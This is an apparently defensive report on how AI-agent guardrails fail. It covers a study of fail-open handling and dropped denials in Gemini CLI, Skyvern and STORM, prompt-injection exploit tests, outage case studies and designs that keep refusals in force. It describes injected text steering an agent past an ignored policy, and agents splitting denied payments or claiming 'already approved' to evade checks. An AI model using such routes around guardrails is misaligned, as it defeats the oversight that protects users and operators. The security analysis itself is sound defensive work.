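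Four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, drew up and compared the contracts. The first read the code and described the call's purpose but not how the program carried it out. The second received only that description and derived the constraints the task needed, with an example of what would go wrong without each one. The third received only the code and listed the constraints it enforced. The fourth compared the two lists. The researchers kept the agents separate because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook the constraints it omits.

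A *gap* is any expected constraint that the code doesn't fully enforce. The code may enforce it only in some cases, too late, too weakly, or not at all. The worst kind of gap is a *conflict*, where the code permits what the contract forbids.

Three of the researchers then checked the AI agents' work, making 17,428 judgments. Two labelled items independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. The reviewers judged the expected contracts without access to the code. Their agreement on these was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1 but only 0.60 by Cohen's kappa. Kappa can be low when nearly every item gets the same label, and the reviewers accepted most of the AI agents' work. The scores are good evidence that both reviewers seldom objected, but weaker evidence that they objected to the same things.

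The method also isn't completely blind, because an agent that had read the code wrote the description that each expected contract depends on. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for revealing too much about the implementation, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. A harder problem is that an expected contract may require more than the program needs. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring every constraint to prevent a specific failure, but another team could reasonably have written somewhat different contracts.

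### Many checks but few complete contracts

At 82% of the call sites, the program had checks in code both before and after the call, but 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints were unmet. Only 26 of 492 call sites (5.3%) satisfied their whole contract, and the median call site satisfied a third of its contract. The most common gap was partial coverage, which affected 39% of all expected constraints. Another 15% were missing altogether, and 5% were conflicts.

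The 5.3% figure mostly follows from the 63% figure, because the tasks that call sites performed had a median of four expected constraints. If a program had an independent 37% chance of meeting each of four constraints, it would meet all four about 2% of the time (0.37⁴). The 5.3% figure also makes the problem look worse than it is, since a site can miss its full contract because of something as harmless as an unchecked blank field.

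The contrast with the 82% is more useful because it shows how little we can learn from counting checks. Programs often check a reply's form but not its meaning. An agent may confirm that a reply contains a tool call without confirming that it offered the model that tool. The most common constraints that programs enforced on replies extracted or cleaned up the useful part of the text (557), followed by error handling and retries (479). Only 114 compared a value with a permitted list or range. This is consistent with agent developers mainly wanting the program to keep running.

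The programs missed only slightly fewer of the expected constraints at call sites where the model's reply determined what happened next (61%) than at other call sites (66%).

### Replies that the program can't use

Weng and colleagues sorted the gaps into ten patterns. In the one they call *fail-open handling*, the program should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They found 146 such gaps, in 30 of the 40 agents. These are about 9% of all 1,697 gaps, but they account for 44% of the conflicts, the worst verdict (57 of 130).

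The label also covers more than "fail open" usually does in security. The researchers' example is JARVIS, an agent that picks tools for a task and makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains "yes". JARVIS can't distinguish "no" from a garbled reply, which is a defect, but it takes no action in either case, so a security engineer would say that it fails closed. Therefore, not all of the 146 gaps let an unchecked action go ahead.

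### Gemini CLI: a failure that becomes an approval

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". According to Weng and colleagues, five of the six code paths by which the check can finish allow the call, though this doesn't measure how often calls are allowed in practice.

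Two later guards in Gemini CLI would block the tool call if a checker raised an exception. They never get the chance, because the policy check has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval. In simplified Python, with one of the two guards:

```python
def policy_check(call):
    try:
        return read_decision(ask_model(call))
    except Exception:
        return "allow"

def later_guard(call):
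    try:
        return policy_check(call)
    except Exception:
        return "deny"      # the failure never gets this far
```

A reviewer who read only `later_guard` would conclude that the system fails closed. The defect is a check failure rather than a dropped denial, because a readable "deny" still works.

The check shares its name, Conseca, with a design in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). In that design, a model writes a policy for the user's task, and then a deterministic enforcer tests each action against it. Gemini CLI also uses a model to test the actions, which adds a step where the model's reply can be blank or unreadable.

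Gemini CLI handles a missing answer more cautiously in its separate rule-based engine, which can require a person's approval for a tool call. If the program is running with nobody there to ask, the engine treats that rule as a denial, according to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*.

Few users may be exposed to the flaw, because Gemini CLI's settings page lists the model-based check as off by default. The page describes the check as "an additional layer of protection against unintended actions". A user who turns it on has presumably decided that the normal protections aren't enough, and would be surprised that it gives no protection whenever the model's reply is unreadable.

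### Skyvern: a denial that nobody reads

Skyvern operates a web browser on a user's behalf and has a policy engine that checks the actions its model proposes. In tests by Weng and colleagues, attacker-controlled text led the model to propose a click that the policy forbade. The policy engine denied the click in every run, but Skyvern's dispatcher never reads the decision, and the attack succeeded in four of five runs. The researchers attributed the one failure to a flagged link to another domain, not to the denial.

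This is a dropped denial, as in version C of the payment program. Weng and colleagues describe Skyvern's policy as one that "only observes". A team trying out a new policy might build this on purpose, as in the observe mode of the policy server described earlier, so we can't tell from the code alone whether anybody made a mistake. But a user who relies on the policy for protection is equally exposed whether or not it was deliberate.

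### STORM: any reply except "No"

STORM writes Wikipedia-like articles. Before it starts, it asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it otherwise.

Both kinds of fault can occur here. If the model denies the topic with a lowercase "no", the program ignores the denial. If the model declines to answer or returns a blank reply, it has made no decision, but the program approves the topic anyway. The program can also reject a topic the model approved, because a reply such as "Nothing wrong with this topic" begins with "No".

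STORM does refuse the topic if the call to the model raises an exception, so a test that only disconnects the model would miss the fault, as it would with version C.

Blank replies are a practical concern for any guardrail that is a model. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer and can reach their output limit before producing any visible text. NVIDIA warns about this in its documentation for NeMo Guardrails. By default, the toolkit's checks on prompts and replies treat a blank answer as unsafe and block the message. Its fact-checking rail has a special rule for blank answers, because the scoring code would otherwise accept them. The checks in Gemini CLI and STORM would both accept a blank answer.

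| Agent and situation | Did the check reach a denial? | What the program does | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI: request fails, or reply is unreadable | no | allows the tool call | check failure |
| Skyvern: policy forbids a click | yes | clicks without reading the denial | dropped denial |
| STORM: reply is blank or declines to answer | no | approves the topic | check failure |
| STORM: reply is a lower-case "no" | yes | approves the topic | dropped denial |

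None of the ten patterns is specifically for denials that a program ignores, so the study can provide examples of such denials but not a count.

### How many of the gaps matter

Weng and colleagues next asked which gaps could lead to harm. They counted a gap as exploitable if a bad value in the model's reply could reach code that would act on it, whether the value came from an attacker's text or the model's own error. This excluded 83% of the gaps, leaving 290. They then asked whether enforcing each missing constraint would break or narrow the path to harm. Often it would do neither, because the harmful value got through for some other reason.

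| Pattern | Gaps | Exploitable | Constraint would break the path | Constraint would narrow the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed action not checked against the permitted ones | 138 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Check that covers only some paths | 101 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| All ten patterns and a few unsorted gaps | 1,697 | 290 | 48 | 66 |

Fail-open gaps were about as likely to be exploitable as gaps overall (16% compared with 17%). But in 22 of the 23 exploitable fail-open gaps, fixing the handler would have had no effect on the attack, and in the other it would only have narrowed the attack path. This is probably because an attacker usually wants the model to return a readable reply that proposes something harmful, which doesn't involve the code that mishandles unreadable replies.

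Weng and colleagues seem to give fail-open handling more prominence than these results justify. They feature it in one of their nine main findings and advise developers to "fail closed on every path". The advice is reasonable, but it rests on the Gemini CLI example and general security principles, with very little support from their own exploit tests. Those tests much more strongly support checking that a proposed action is one the program offered. JARVIS, for example, picked a tool from outside its list of candidates in all five test runs, with no attacker involved.

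The tests were also poorly suited to measuring the harm from failing open. The researchers looked for bad replies, but a guardrail often fails because it gets no reply, as in a timeout. They excluded defects in parsing or retry code that all of a call site's outputs share, and that code is a natural place for a fail-open handler. They also excluded gaps that need a non-default setting, which seems to rule out Gemini CLI's policy check, their best example. The one case in the table therefore shows that these particular attacks seldom depended on failing open, but it is weak evidence that failing open is harmless.

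The same tests provide more evidence for dropped denials than for failed checks, but that evidence comes from a single program, Skyvern. It ignored a denial, which allowed a real attack against the agent's own code to succeed.

### Runtime tests and patches

The 114 gaps on a path to harm involved 60 separate mechanisms, because several gaps often share a cause. The researchers triggered 38 of these mechanisms, 36 of them with a real model. They tried each attack in up to ten wordings, stopped at the first that worked, and then ran that wording five more times. This procedure can show that an attack is possible, but its success rate would be a poor measure of how often the attack works in ordinary use.

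The program's own checks were rarely the reason an attack failed. In 15 of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, the model or the service running it declined to produce the harmful value. Khoj, a personal assistant, skips an authorization check when it carries out tool calls. All ten attempts to exploit this failed, but only because the model refused, ignored the request or used the wrong format. A company could lose that protection by switching to a model that complies more readily, even if its code stayed the same.

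Weng and colleagues then wrote a patch for each of the 38 triggered mechanisms that enforced the missing constraint in code. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. All 38 stopped the original attack, and 35 also stopped a variation on it. They judged 23 of the mechanisms to be fully closed. The other 15 still carried some risk, for example because a complete fix would have required judging the meaning of a text or using a stronger sandbox than the agent had. Existing tests could run offline for 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all passed, so the patches probably didn't break much.

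This is encouraging for Skyvern, whose mechanism was among the 38. But it provides almost no evidence about repairing fail-open handlers, because at most one of the patched gaps was of that type. The patches mostly dealt with other problems, such as running model-written code or displaying a model's text in a browser without cleaning it first.

The researchers reported all 38 mechanisms privately to the agents' maintainers, along with the patches. Their paper includes no replies, so it doesn't show whether Skyvern's developers considered the unread denial a bug.

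### How far the results extend

All 40 agents are open source, and the researchers examined one version of each. Companies' private agents may be better or worse, and some of the 40 have probably changed since. The study left out agent frameworks and toolkits that aren't agents, so it didn't test defaults such as LangChain's logging of exceptions from callbacks. The researchers ran all the trigger tests on a single model, deepseek-v4-flash, instead of the model each agent normally uses. Another model might have refused more or fewer of the attacks.

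Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks directly and found a fault that careful exception handling wouldn't fix. Five of them, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, let a developer require a person's approval before an action. In all five, only that action was paused, and any other action the model had proposed in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding.

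Suppose the invoice agent proposes changing a supplier's bank details, which needs approval, and at the same time proposes paying that supplier a small sum, which doesn't. The payment can go out before anyone reviews the change. If the reviewer then rejects the change, the code doesn't swallow the rejection and the bank details stay the same, but the payment has already been made.

Khan ran real models on the unmodified frameworks and saw this happen in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate depends heavily on the task, because the model has to propose both actions at once. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan leaves open whether the behavior is a bug or a design choice, though the frameworks' documentation would lead most developers to expect a full stop.

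Ordinary tests can miss faults in the code around a guardrail even when a developer has taken the problem seriously. The policy server in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* came with its own test cases, and none of them revealed that one of its four connections skipped the policy check for certain very large numbers. The server's developer found the fault only after generating another 1,360 cases, five of which exposed it. The decisions and records matched in all the other comparisons, 1,865 per run.

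*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) takes a different approach. It describes a tool that looks for expected checks near the code that runs or retries an agent's actions, and warns if it finds none. These checks mainly confirm that the agent's information about the screen or program is still correct, so they aren't guardrails, but the same approach could find a payment with no guardrail call nearby. It might well miss the problem in Skyvern, where the code includes the check but lacks the line that acts on its result.

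Faults like this can also last a long time because nothing crashes. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, found that many bugs triggered by a model's reply produced no visible error and developers often lacked a clear test for whether the result was right. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. People noticed about 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and the longest were in the connections between components, where no test ran.

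## Outage reports and the case for letting requests through

OWASP lists failing open among the main risks to web applications, and Weng and colleagues advise agent developers to fail closed on every path. Engineers who keep large services running often disagree. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare had outages in which a fault in a protective system took down working services, and both companies promised to let more requests through when such a system fails. Both promises concerned failed checks, and neither company proposed ignoring a decision to block.

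### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before a request from a customer's program reaches a Google Cloud service, a system called Service Control checks that the request is authorized and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. According to Google's incident report, which one affected customer copied into Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a quota check that Google added to Service Control on 29 May caused the outage. The new code could not handle a policy with blank fields. Google released it region by region without problems because no policy at the time triggered the faulty code.

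At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, and crashed again, so requests failed even when they were within quota.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40. One large region took much longer, because its copies of Service Control all restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. According to Google's status updates, collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the main incident lasted three hours, and the last product recovered about seven and a half hours after the start. Google listed more than 80 affected products, including Gmail and Google Drive, and Spotify also had problems.

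Google said it would split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it could still serve requests if a check failed. Failing open is easy to defend for a quota. A customer who exceeds a usage limit for an hour uses some extra computing capacity, whereas the crash cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. But Service Control also checks authorization, and failing open there could give one customer access to another's data. Google did not say which checks would fail open.

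Failing open might not have helped every customer. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company that measured the outage from outside, reported in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that requests to Spotify kept returning 401, the web's code for "unauthorized". It inferred that some copies of Service Control had kept running and read the blank fields as "no permissions". If so, the fault looked like a denial, and a setting for failed checks would not have applied. The remedy in that case is to reject a malformed policy before using it, because a program that overrode these false denials would also override real ones.

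### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare's chief executive explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) that the model reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to make the prediction. The file normally listed about 60 features, but on 18 November a change to a database's permissions filled it with duplicates and pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software that routes traffic had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors got error pages.

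The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic.

Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Because that score meant "bot", customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Their sites in effect failed closed, even though the software kept running after the check failed. A developer who gives a guardrail a default score has to check how later code uses it.

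The second outage, on 5 December, began while Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out a defence to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so they switched the tool off. According to Cloudflare (2025), the older routing software correctly skipped the tool's test rules, which were still on trial and did not yet protect anyone, but then tried to read the results those rules would have produced. The bug had been there for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The news site TechInformed named the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai among the services that went down.

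Cloudflare then announced "Fail-Open" error handling. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the software would log the error and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Cloudflare called its earlier practice of dropping requests in such cases "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic", and said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

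The version Cloudflare had finished by spring 2026 was more selective. Its critical products now fall back on the last working configuration, an approach it calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, the product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot file broke again, the software would keep using the old file, and would let traffic through unscored only if it had no old file. Cloudflare also began releasing most configuration changes gradually, so a bad file should reach only a small part of the network before a person or an automatic test detects it.

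### Why operators prefer to fail open

These outages make a good case for failing open when a check protects against something minor. Three hours without bot scores would have let some unwanted bots onto customers' websites, but that would have been far better than losing the websites for three hours, even for customers who had bought bot protection.

A check that fails closed adds another way for the service to stop, and it needs frequent updates to keep up with attackers. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, treats the choice between failing open and failing closed as a trade-off between security and reliability, like the decision to rush out a security patch. Both Cloudflare outages involved security systems whose settings could change worldwide within minutes or less. If every bad guardrail update stops the business, the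 guardrail's owners may well update it less often, and it will get worse.

Failing closed can weaken security in other ways. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new services "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo those changes. A finance team whose payment agent has been down since morning will probably find another way to pay, perhaps one with no guardrail.

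It can even lock out the people trying to fix the problem. Cloudflare admitted in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for avoiding further outages, that its security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed in both incidents. In November, many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Cloudflare has since given staff backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

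All of this evidence comes from accidental outages, though. Google did not report anyone trying to get a harmful request through while Service Control was crashing. The case for failing open is much weaker if an attacker can choose when the check fails.

### Revocation checks that an attacker could block

For years, web browsers used a check that failed open. When a website's certificate becomes unsafe before it expires, for example because someone has stolen its secret key, the certificate authority *revokes* it. Browsers used to ask the authority for a certificate's status while connecting to a site, through a service called OCSP, and accepted the certificate if no answer came. Browser engineers call this *soft-fail*. Under *hard-fail*, the browser would instead reject the certificate.

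Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the flaw in a 2012 blog post on ImperialViolet, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*. To use a stolen key against someone, an attacker has to intercept that person's traffic, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. The attacker can then usually block the browser's request to the authority as well. When no answer arrives, the browser soft-fails and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", since it might work 99% of the time but would fail whenever someone needed it.

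Langley thought soft-fail was "completely useless" but still the only workable choice for browsers. In a later post, ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley pointed out that many hotel Wi-Fi networks have a login page that needs a certificate but block access to the certificate authority until the guest has logged in. Under hard-fail, where browsers fail closed, the guest could never log in. Anyone who knocked an authority's server offline would also take down the many websites that used its certificates, which would make these servers an attractive new target for attackers.

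Chrome stopped checking certificates for revocation online. Instead, Google began sending browsers a list of important revocations in advance. An attacker can still block the list, but has to keep blocking it from the moment of revocation onward, which is much harder than blocking one check during the attack.

Langley did find a use for soft-fail. Suppose a criminal emails someone a program signed with a revoked certificate. The criminal probably can't interfere with the victim's internet connection, so the revocation check will usually get an answer and is worth having even though it fails open. The value of a soft-fail check therefore depends on whether the person who benefits from a failure can also cause one.

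Outsiders can influence the load on many guardrails. If the invoice agent's guardrail is a model that reads suppliers' emails, anyone who can email the company can affect how much computation the guardrail does. Research in 2026 found that attackers can overload model-based guardrails. A fixed rule that compares a payment with a limit gives outsiders far less opportunity to do this.

Browsers have mostly moved away from checking online whether a certificate has been revoked. Chrome generally makes no such checks, according to the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind it, and relies on a list of some revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts that subset at about 1% of all revocations, or 35,000 of four million. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, now downloads a compressed list meant to cover every revoked certificate that appears in public certificate logs, and updates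 it every 12 hours. From version 142, Firefox no longer uses OCSP for ordinary website certificates. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which site someone was visiting.

The lists also have gaps. In APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), Geoff Huston reports that he revoked a test certificate in April 2026, waited 48 hours, and then visited the site in Firefox, Chrome and Safari. All three accepted the certificate. He tested only one certificate and did not establish why Firefox's supposedly complete list had missed it, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens.

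Langley's preferred solution was to issue certificates that last only a few days. An authority could then revoke a certificate by not renewing it, and could be offline for several hours without anyone noticing. This has some of the advantages of both policies, since a short failure does no harm and a long one eventually blocks access. The industry is moving slowly in that direction. Let's Encrypt is cutting the lifetime of its certificates from 90 days to 45, but Huston considers 45 days far too long to stop attacks that take minutes.

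### Comparing the costs

A simple model shows how much the choice depends on who is causing the failures. Consider only the requests on which the check fails. Let *h* be the share of them that are harmful, *L* the average loss from letting a harmful one through, and *B* the average cost of stopping a legitimate one. Failing open costs *hL* per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *h*)*B*. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

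*hL* > (1 − *h*)*B*

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the company $5,000 and stopping a legitimate one costs $1 in staff time:

| Harmful share, *h* | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | about $1.00 | fail open |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5.00 | about $1.00 | fail closed |

The two policies cost the same when *h* = *B*/(*L* + *B*), which here is 1 in 5,001. With these invented prices, failing open can be the cheaper policy even though a single mistake costs 5,000 times as much as a delay.

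Suppose the guardrail times out on 10,000 payments over some period, and one of them is fraudulent. Failing open costs $5,000, and failing closed costs $9,999. Then a fraudster learns how to make the guardrail time out and submits nine more fraudulent payments. Nobody would notice nine extra requests among 10,000 on a graph of failures. But *h* has risen to about 1 in 1,000, and failing open now costs $50,000, while failing closed still costs $9,999.

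So an operator can't safely estimate *h* from last year's accidental outages, or from the share of fraud among all payments. A fail-open policy also gives fraudsters a reason to cause failures, so adopting it may raise *h*.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the business prefers a guardrail that fails closed, because overloading it stops everyone's payments, as Langley feared would happen with revocation servers. In the model, such an attack adds many legitimate requests to the failures and may lower *h*. It may also raise *B*, because a supplier who can wait an hour for payment may stop deliveries after a week.

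Operators also can't count on recognizing an attack in time to change the policy. During Cloudflare's November outage, the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated, and the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. The team at first suspected a large attack, but the cause was its own database. A team could just as easily mistake an attack for an internal fault.

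The same arithmetic gives a different result for denials. A failed check provides no information about the request, so *h* may be tiny, but a denial is evidence that something is wrong with the payment. Even if 99% of denials were mistaken, *h* among denied payments would be 1 in 100. Letting them all through would cost an average of $50 per payment, compared with $0.99 for stopping them all. At these prices, ignoring denials would save money only if fewer than 1 in 5,001 were correct, and a company should replace a guardrail that inaccurate.

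### Settings for failed checks

Some infrastructure software makes this choice an explicit setting. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, can send each proposed change to an outside checker, called an *admission webhook*. If the call to the checker times out or returns an error, Kubernetes rejects the change when `failurePolicy` is set to `Fail` and lets it through when it is set to `Ignore`. The current version of the interface defaults to `Fail`, although an earlier test version defaulted to `Ignore`. If the checker returns a rejection, Kubernetes rejects the change under either setting.

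The `Fail` setting can cause a lockout like Cloudflare's. If the checker runs on the cluster it protects and crashes, Kubernetes may need the checker's approval to restart it. Administrators avoid this by exempting the checker's own programs from the check.

Envoy, a program that routes traffic between services, can check each request with an outside authorization service. If that service doesn't respond, Envoy rejects the request by default, because its `failure_mode_allow` setting is off. But Envoy's separate filter for limiting how many requests a user may send lets requests through by default if the service behind it fails. Google would need to make the same distinction between quotas and authorization in Service Control.

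When Envoy's `failure_mode_allow` setting is on, Envoy treats any server error (status codes 500 to 599) as a failed check and lets the request through. If a guardrail raises an exception to deny a request, and its web framework turns that exception into a 500 error, Envoy will let the request through. To block it, the guardrail has to return a code such as 403. Envoy can also add a header to each request it lets through after a failure, so the application behind it can refuse to do anything risky with an unchecked request.

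AI gateways have begun to offer the same choice. AISIX, for example, has a `fail_open` setting for its guardrails. Such a setting is useful mainly because people can find, question and test it. In version A of the payment program, by contrast, changing the policy for failed checks would mean editing the handler that also swallows denials.

### Between open and closed

A single setting for the whole agent is often too crude. Cloudflare made several different choices on 12 June 2025, when an outage at an outside cloud provider disabled a storage system that many of its products used. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes a disruption of almost two and a half hours. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed by design and refused every login that depended on a user's identity. Gateway, which filters a company's traffic,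 also failed closed so that nothing could bypass customers' rules.

For Turnstile, Cloudflare used emergency switches to let visitors continue without one of the usual steps. Engineers knew that a visitor's proof of having passed the test could then work more than once, but bots still had to pass the test to get a proof.

The invoice agent could have a similar set of rules for when its guardrail gives no answer:

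| Proposed action | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read an invoice or draft a payment | continue | no money moves |
| pay a small sum to a regular supplier | apply a simpler backup check | a mistake costs little |
| pay a supplier whose bank details have changed | hold for a person | fraud is likelier and costs more |
| change the payment limits | refuse | nobody needs this during an outage |

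The first row is a form of read-only operation. The agent can keep working through its invoices and have the payments ready when the guardrail recovers. But "read-only" has to mean that nothing leaves the company, because an agent that can still send email or open any web page can leak a supplier's details without making a payment.

A backup check can be a short list of fixed rules, such as a payment limit and a list of bank accounts the company has paid before. It will stop some good payments and miss some bad ones, but it doesn't depend on a model responding. The backup has to be independent of the main check. Google ran Service Control separately in each region, but the copies crashed together because they all read the same bad policy. A backup model from the same provider, reading the same long email, could easily fail for the same reason as the main model.

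Cloudflare's "fail stale" approach works for a guardrail's rules, since last week's list of forbidden actions is probably still nearly right. It works less well for individual decisions, because a stored approval doesn't cover bank details that have since changed. A company could accept stored approvals for a few hours and cancel them whenever the details change, much as Langley wanted certificates to expire within days.

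Holding payments for a person to review is the safest of these options when a mistake would be expensive, but people are slow and the queue can grow quickly. If 2,000 payments are waiting after a long outage, someone who has to approve them all by the end of the day won't read them carefully. Most of them could go back to the guardrail once it recovers, so a person would need to review only those it still can't decide.

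The program should release that queue gradually. Google's slowest region to recover stayed down because too many restarts reached its database at once, and Cloudflare's control panel went down a second time in November under a backlog of login attempts. A guardrail that has just recovered could time out again if it receives 2,000 payments in one minute. If the policy is to fail open, the agent would then make them all unchecked.

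## Designs that keep a refusal in force

To keep a refusal in force, developers have to change what happens between the guardrail's answer and the payment. Weng and colleagues rank constraints by what it takes to break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs, and one enforced by a code check fails if the check has a bug. A *capability-bound* constraint holds because the program lacks the means to break it, for example when the model is never given a certain tool. The designs below follow roughly that order, from a clearer signal to an application that has no bank credentials.

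### Signals that are hard to ignore

The cheapest change is for the guardrail to return a value that the program must unpack before it can pay:

```python
def send(approval: Approved):
    bank.transfer(approval.payment)

match guardrail.check(payment):
    case Approved() as approval:
        send(approval)
    case Denied(reason):
        hold_for_review(payment, reason)
    case NoDecision(error):
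        hold_for_review(payment, error)
```

Here `send` takes an approval instead of a payment. A type checker would reject version A's last line, `send(payment)`. If the line ran anyway, it would crash before the transfer because a payment has no `payment` field. A timeout gets its own type, `NoDecision`, so it's hard to mistake for an approval or a denial.

Requiring an `Approved` value to send a payment handles both dropped denials and failed checks, provided that only the guardrail creates these values. Python can't guarantee that, so a programmer could bypass the guardrail by writing `send(Approved(payment))`. Rust can allow only the guardrail's module to create `Approved` values.

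Rust also lets developers mark a type as `must_use`, so that the compiler warns when a program ignores a returned value of that type. `Result`, Rust's standard type for success or failure, is marked this way. But by default the code still compiles, and a programmer can silence the warning by putting `let _ =` in front of the call.

A *linter*, which flags likely mistakes in source code, is easier to adopt for existing Python code. The linter Ruff has an optional rule against catch-all handlers, which would flag versions A and B. Its rule against unused variables would flag version C if the code were inside a function. However, the first rule allows handlers that log the full error trace. If a developer replaced `log.warning` with `log.exception` in version A, Ruff would no longer flag version A, but the payment would still go out. Agent loops also contain many catch-all handlers that developers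 want, so a team may well turn the rule off.

An exception's type can also identify a denial. Ravi Engine's *Guardrails*, the documentation for an agent framework, describes a worker process that recognizes denials this way, records the run as `guardrail_tripped`, and does not retry it. This would fix version B, which queues denials for retry along with network faults, but not version A, where a handler catches the exception before it reaches the worker. It also doesn't help when a guardrail check itself fails, because the framework by convention logs the error and continues.

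Agent Assembly raises its exception at the point where the tool would have run. If host code swallows the exception, the tool still does not run, and the host loses only the explanation for the block.

### A denial that the dispatcher remembers

A handler can lose a signal because the signal passes through the host code only once. The framework can instead store each denial and look it up before every tool call:

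```python
def check(call, run):
    decision = evaluate(call)
    if decision.blocked:
        run.save_denial(action_key(call), decision.reason)
        raise Denied(decision.reason)

def dispatch(call, run):
    if run.has_denial(action_key(call)):
        return refusal(call)
    return run_tool(call)
```

The guardrail has to save the denial before it raises the exception. Then, even if version A swallows the exception and asks for the payment, the dispatcher will refuse, as long as every payment goes through the dispatcher. If the host code had to save the denial after catching the exception, version A would lose both the exception and the denial.

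The design prevents denials from being dropped, but it requires one lookup per tool call and storage that survives a restart. It doesn't help when the check itself fails. If the guardrail times out before reaching a decision, no denial is stored and the dispatcher runs the tool call.

**Retries.** If `action_key` uses the invoice number, the guardrail can match a retry that has a new payment reference, but it may also block a legitimate second instalment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that after a timeout an agent may also alter the arguments, split the request or switch tools. If the guardrail denies a $9,000 payment and the agent then proposes three payments of $3,000, a simple key won't match them to the denied one. The guardrail has to evaluate the new proposals on their merits, with the earlier denial as evidence.

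The framework should also limit how many times the agent can retry a faulty tool call. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail can first give the agent feedback on the call. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

**Sub-agents.** If the invoice agent hands a refused payment to a helper with its own empty record, the helper's dispatcher finds no denial. All agents working on the user's task therefore have to share one record. Spending limits must be shared too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two helpers, each of which may buy one. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, a helper has to reserve the single purchase before it acts, which leaves none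 for the other.

**Saved and resumed runs.** OpenAI's Agents SDK can save a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later. If denials exist only in the saved state, restoring Monday's copy on Wednesday erases Tuesday's denial. Denials should therefore be in a separate store that the program doesn't roll back. A restart may also resume work that a person had deliberately stopped if the program's crash marker survives the stop, as Joshi (2026) warns in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design rules for the software around a model.

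**Streamed replies.** An agent may start a tool call before the model has finished its reply. Under Joshi's rule, only read-only calls may start early. If a safety check later refuses the reply, the program cancels the calls that haven't started and tells the model which ones have already run. The invoice agent could look up a supplier while the reply is still arriving, but it would have to wait for the complete reply before paying.

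**Clearing a denial.** Guardrails make mistakes, so someone, such as a named finance manager, must be able to clear a denial, but the agent must not. Joshi lists several ways this can go wrong: an old "always allow" setting overrides a newer denial, a settings page accepts the agent's own credentials, or the model writes "already approved" in the description of its call. Under Joshi's rules, no later step may turn a refusal into an approval, and standing permissions belong in a file that the model can't write to.

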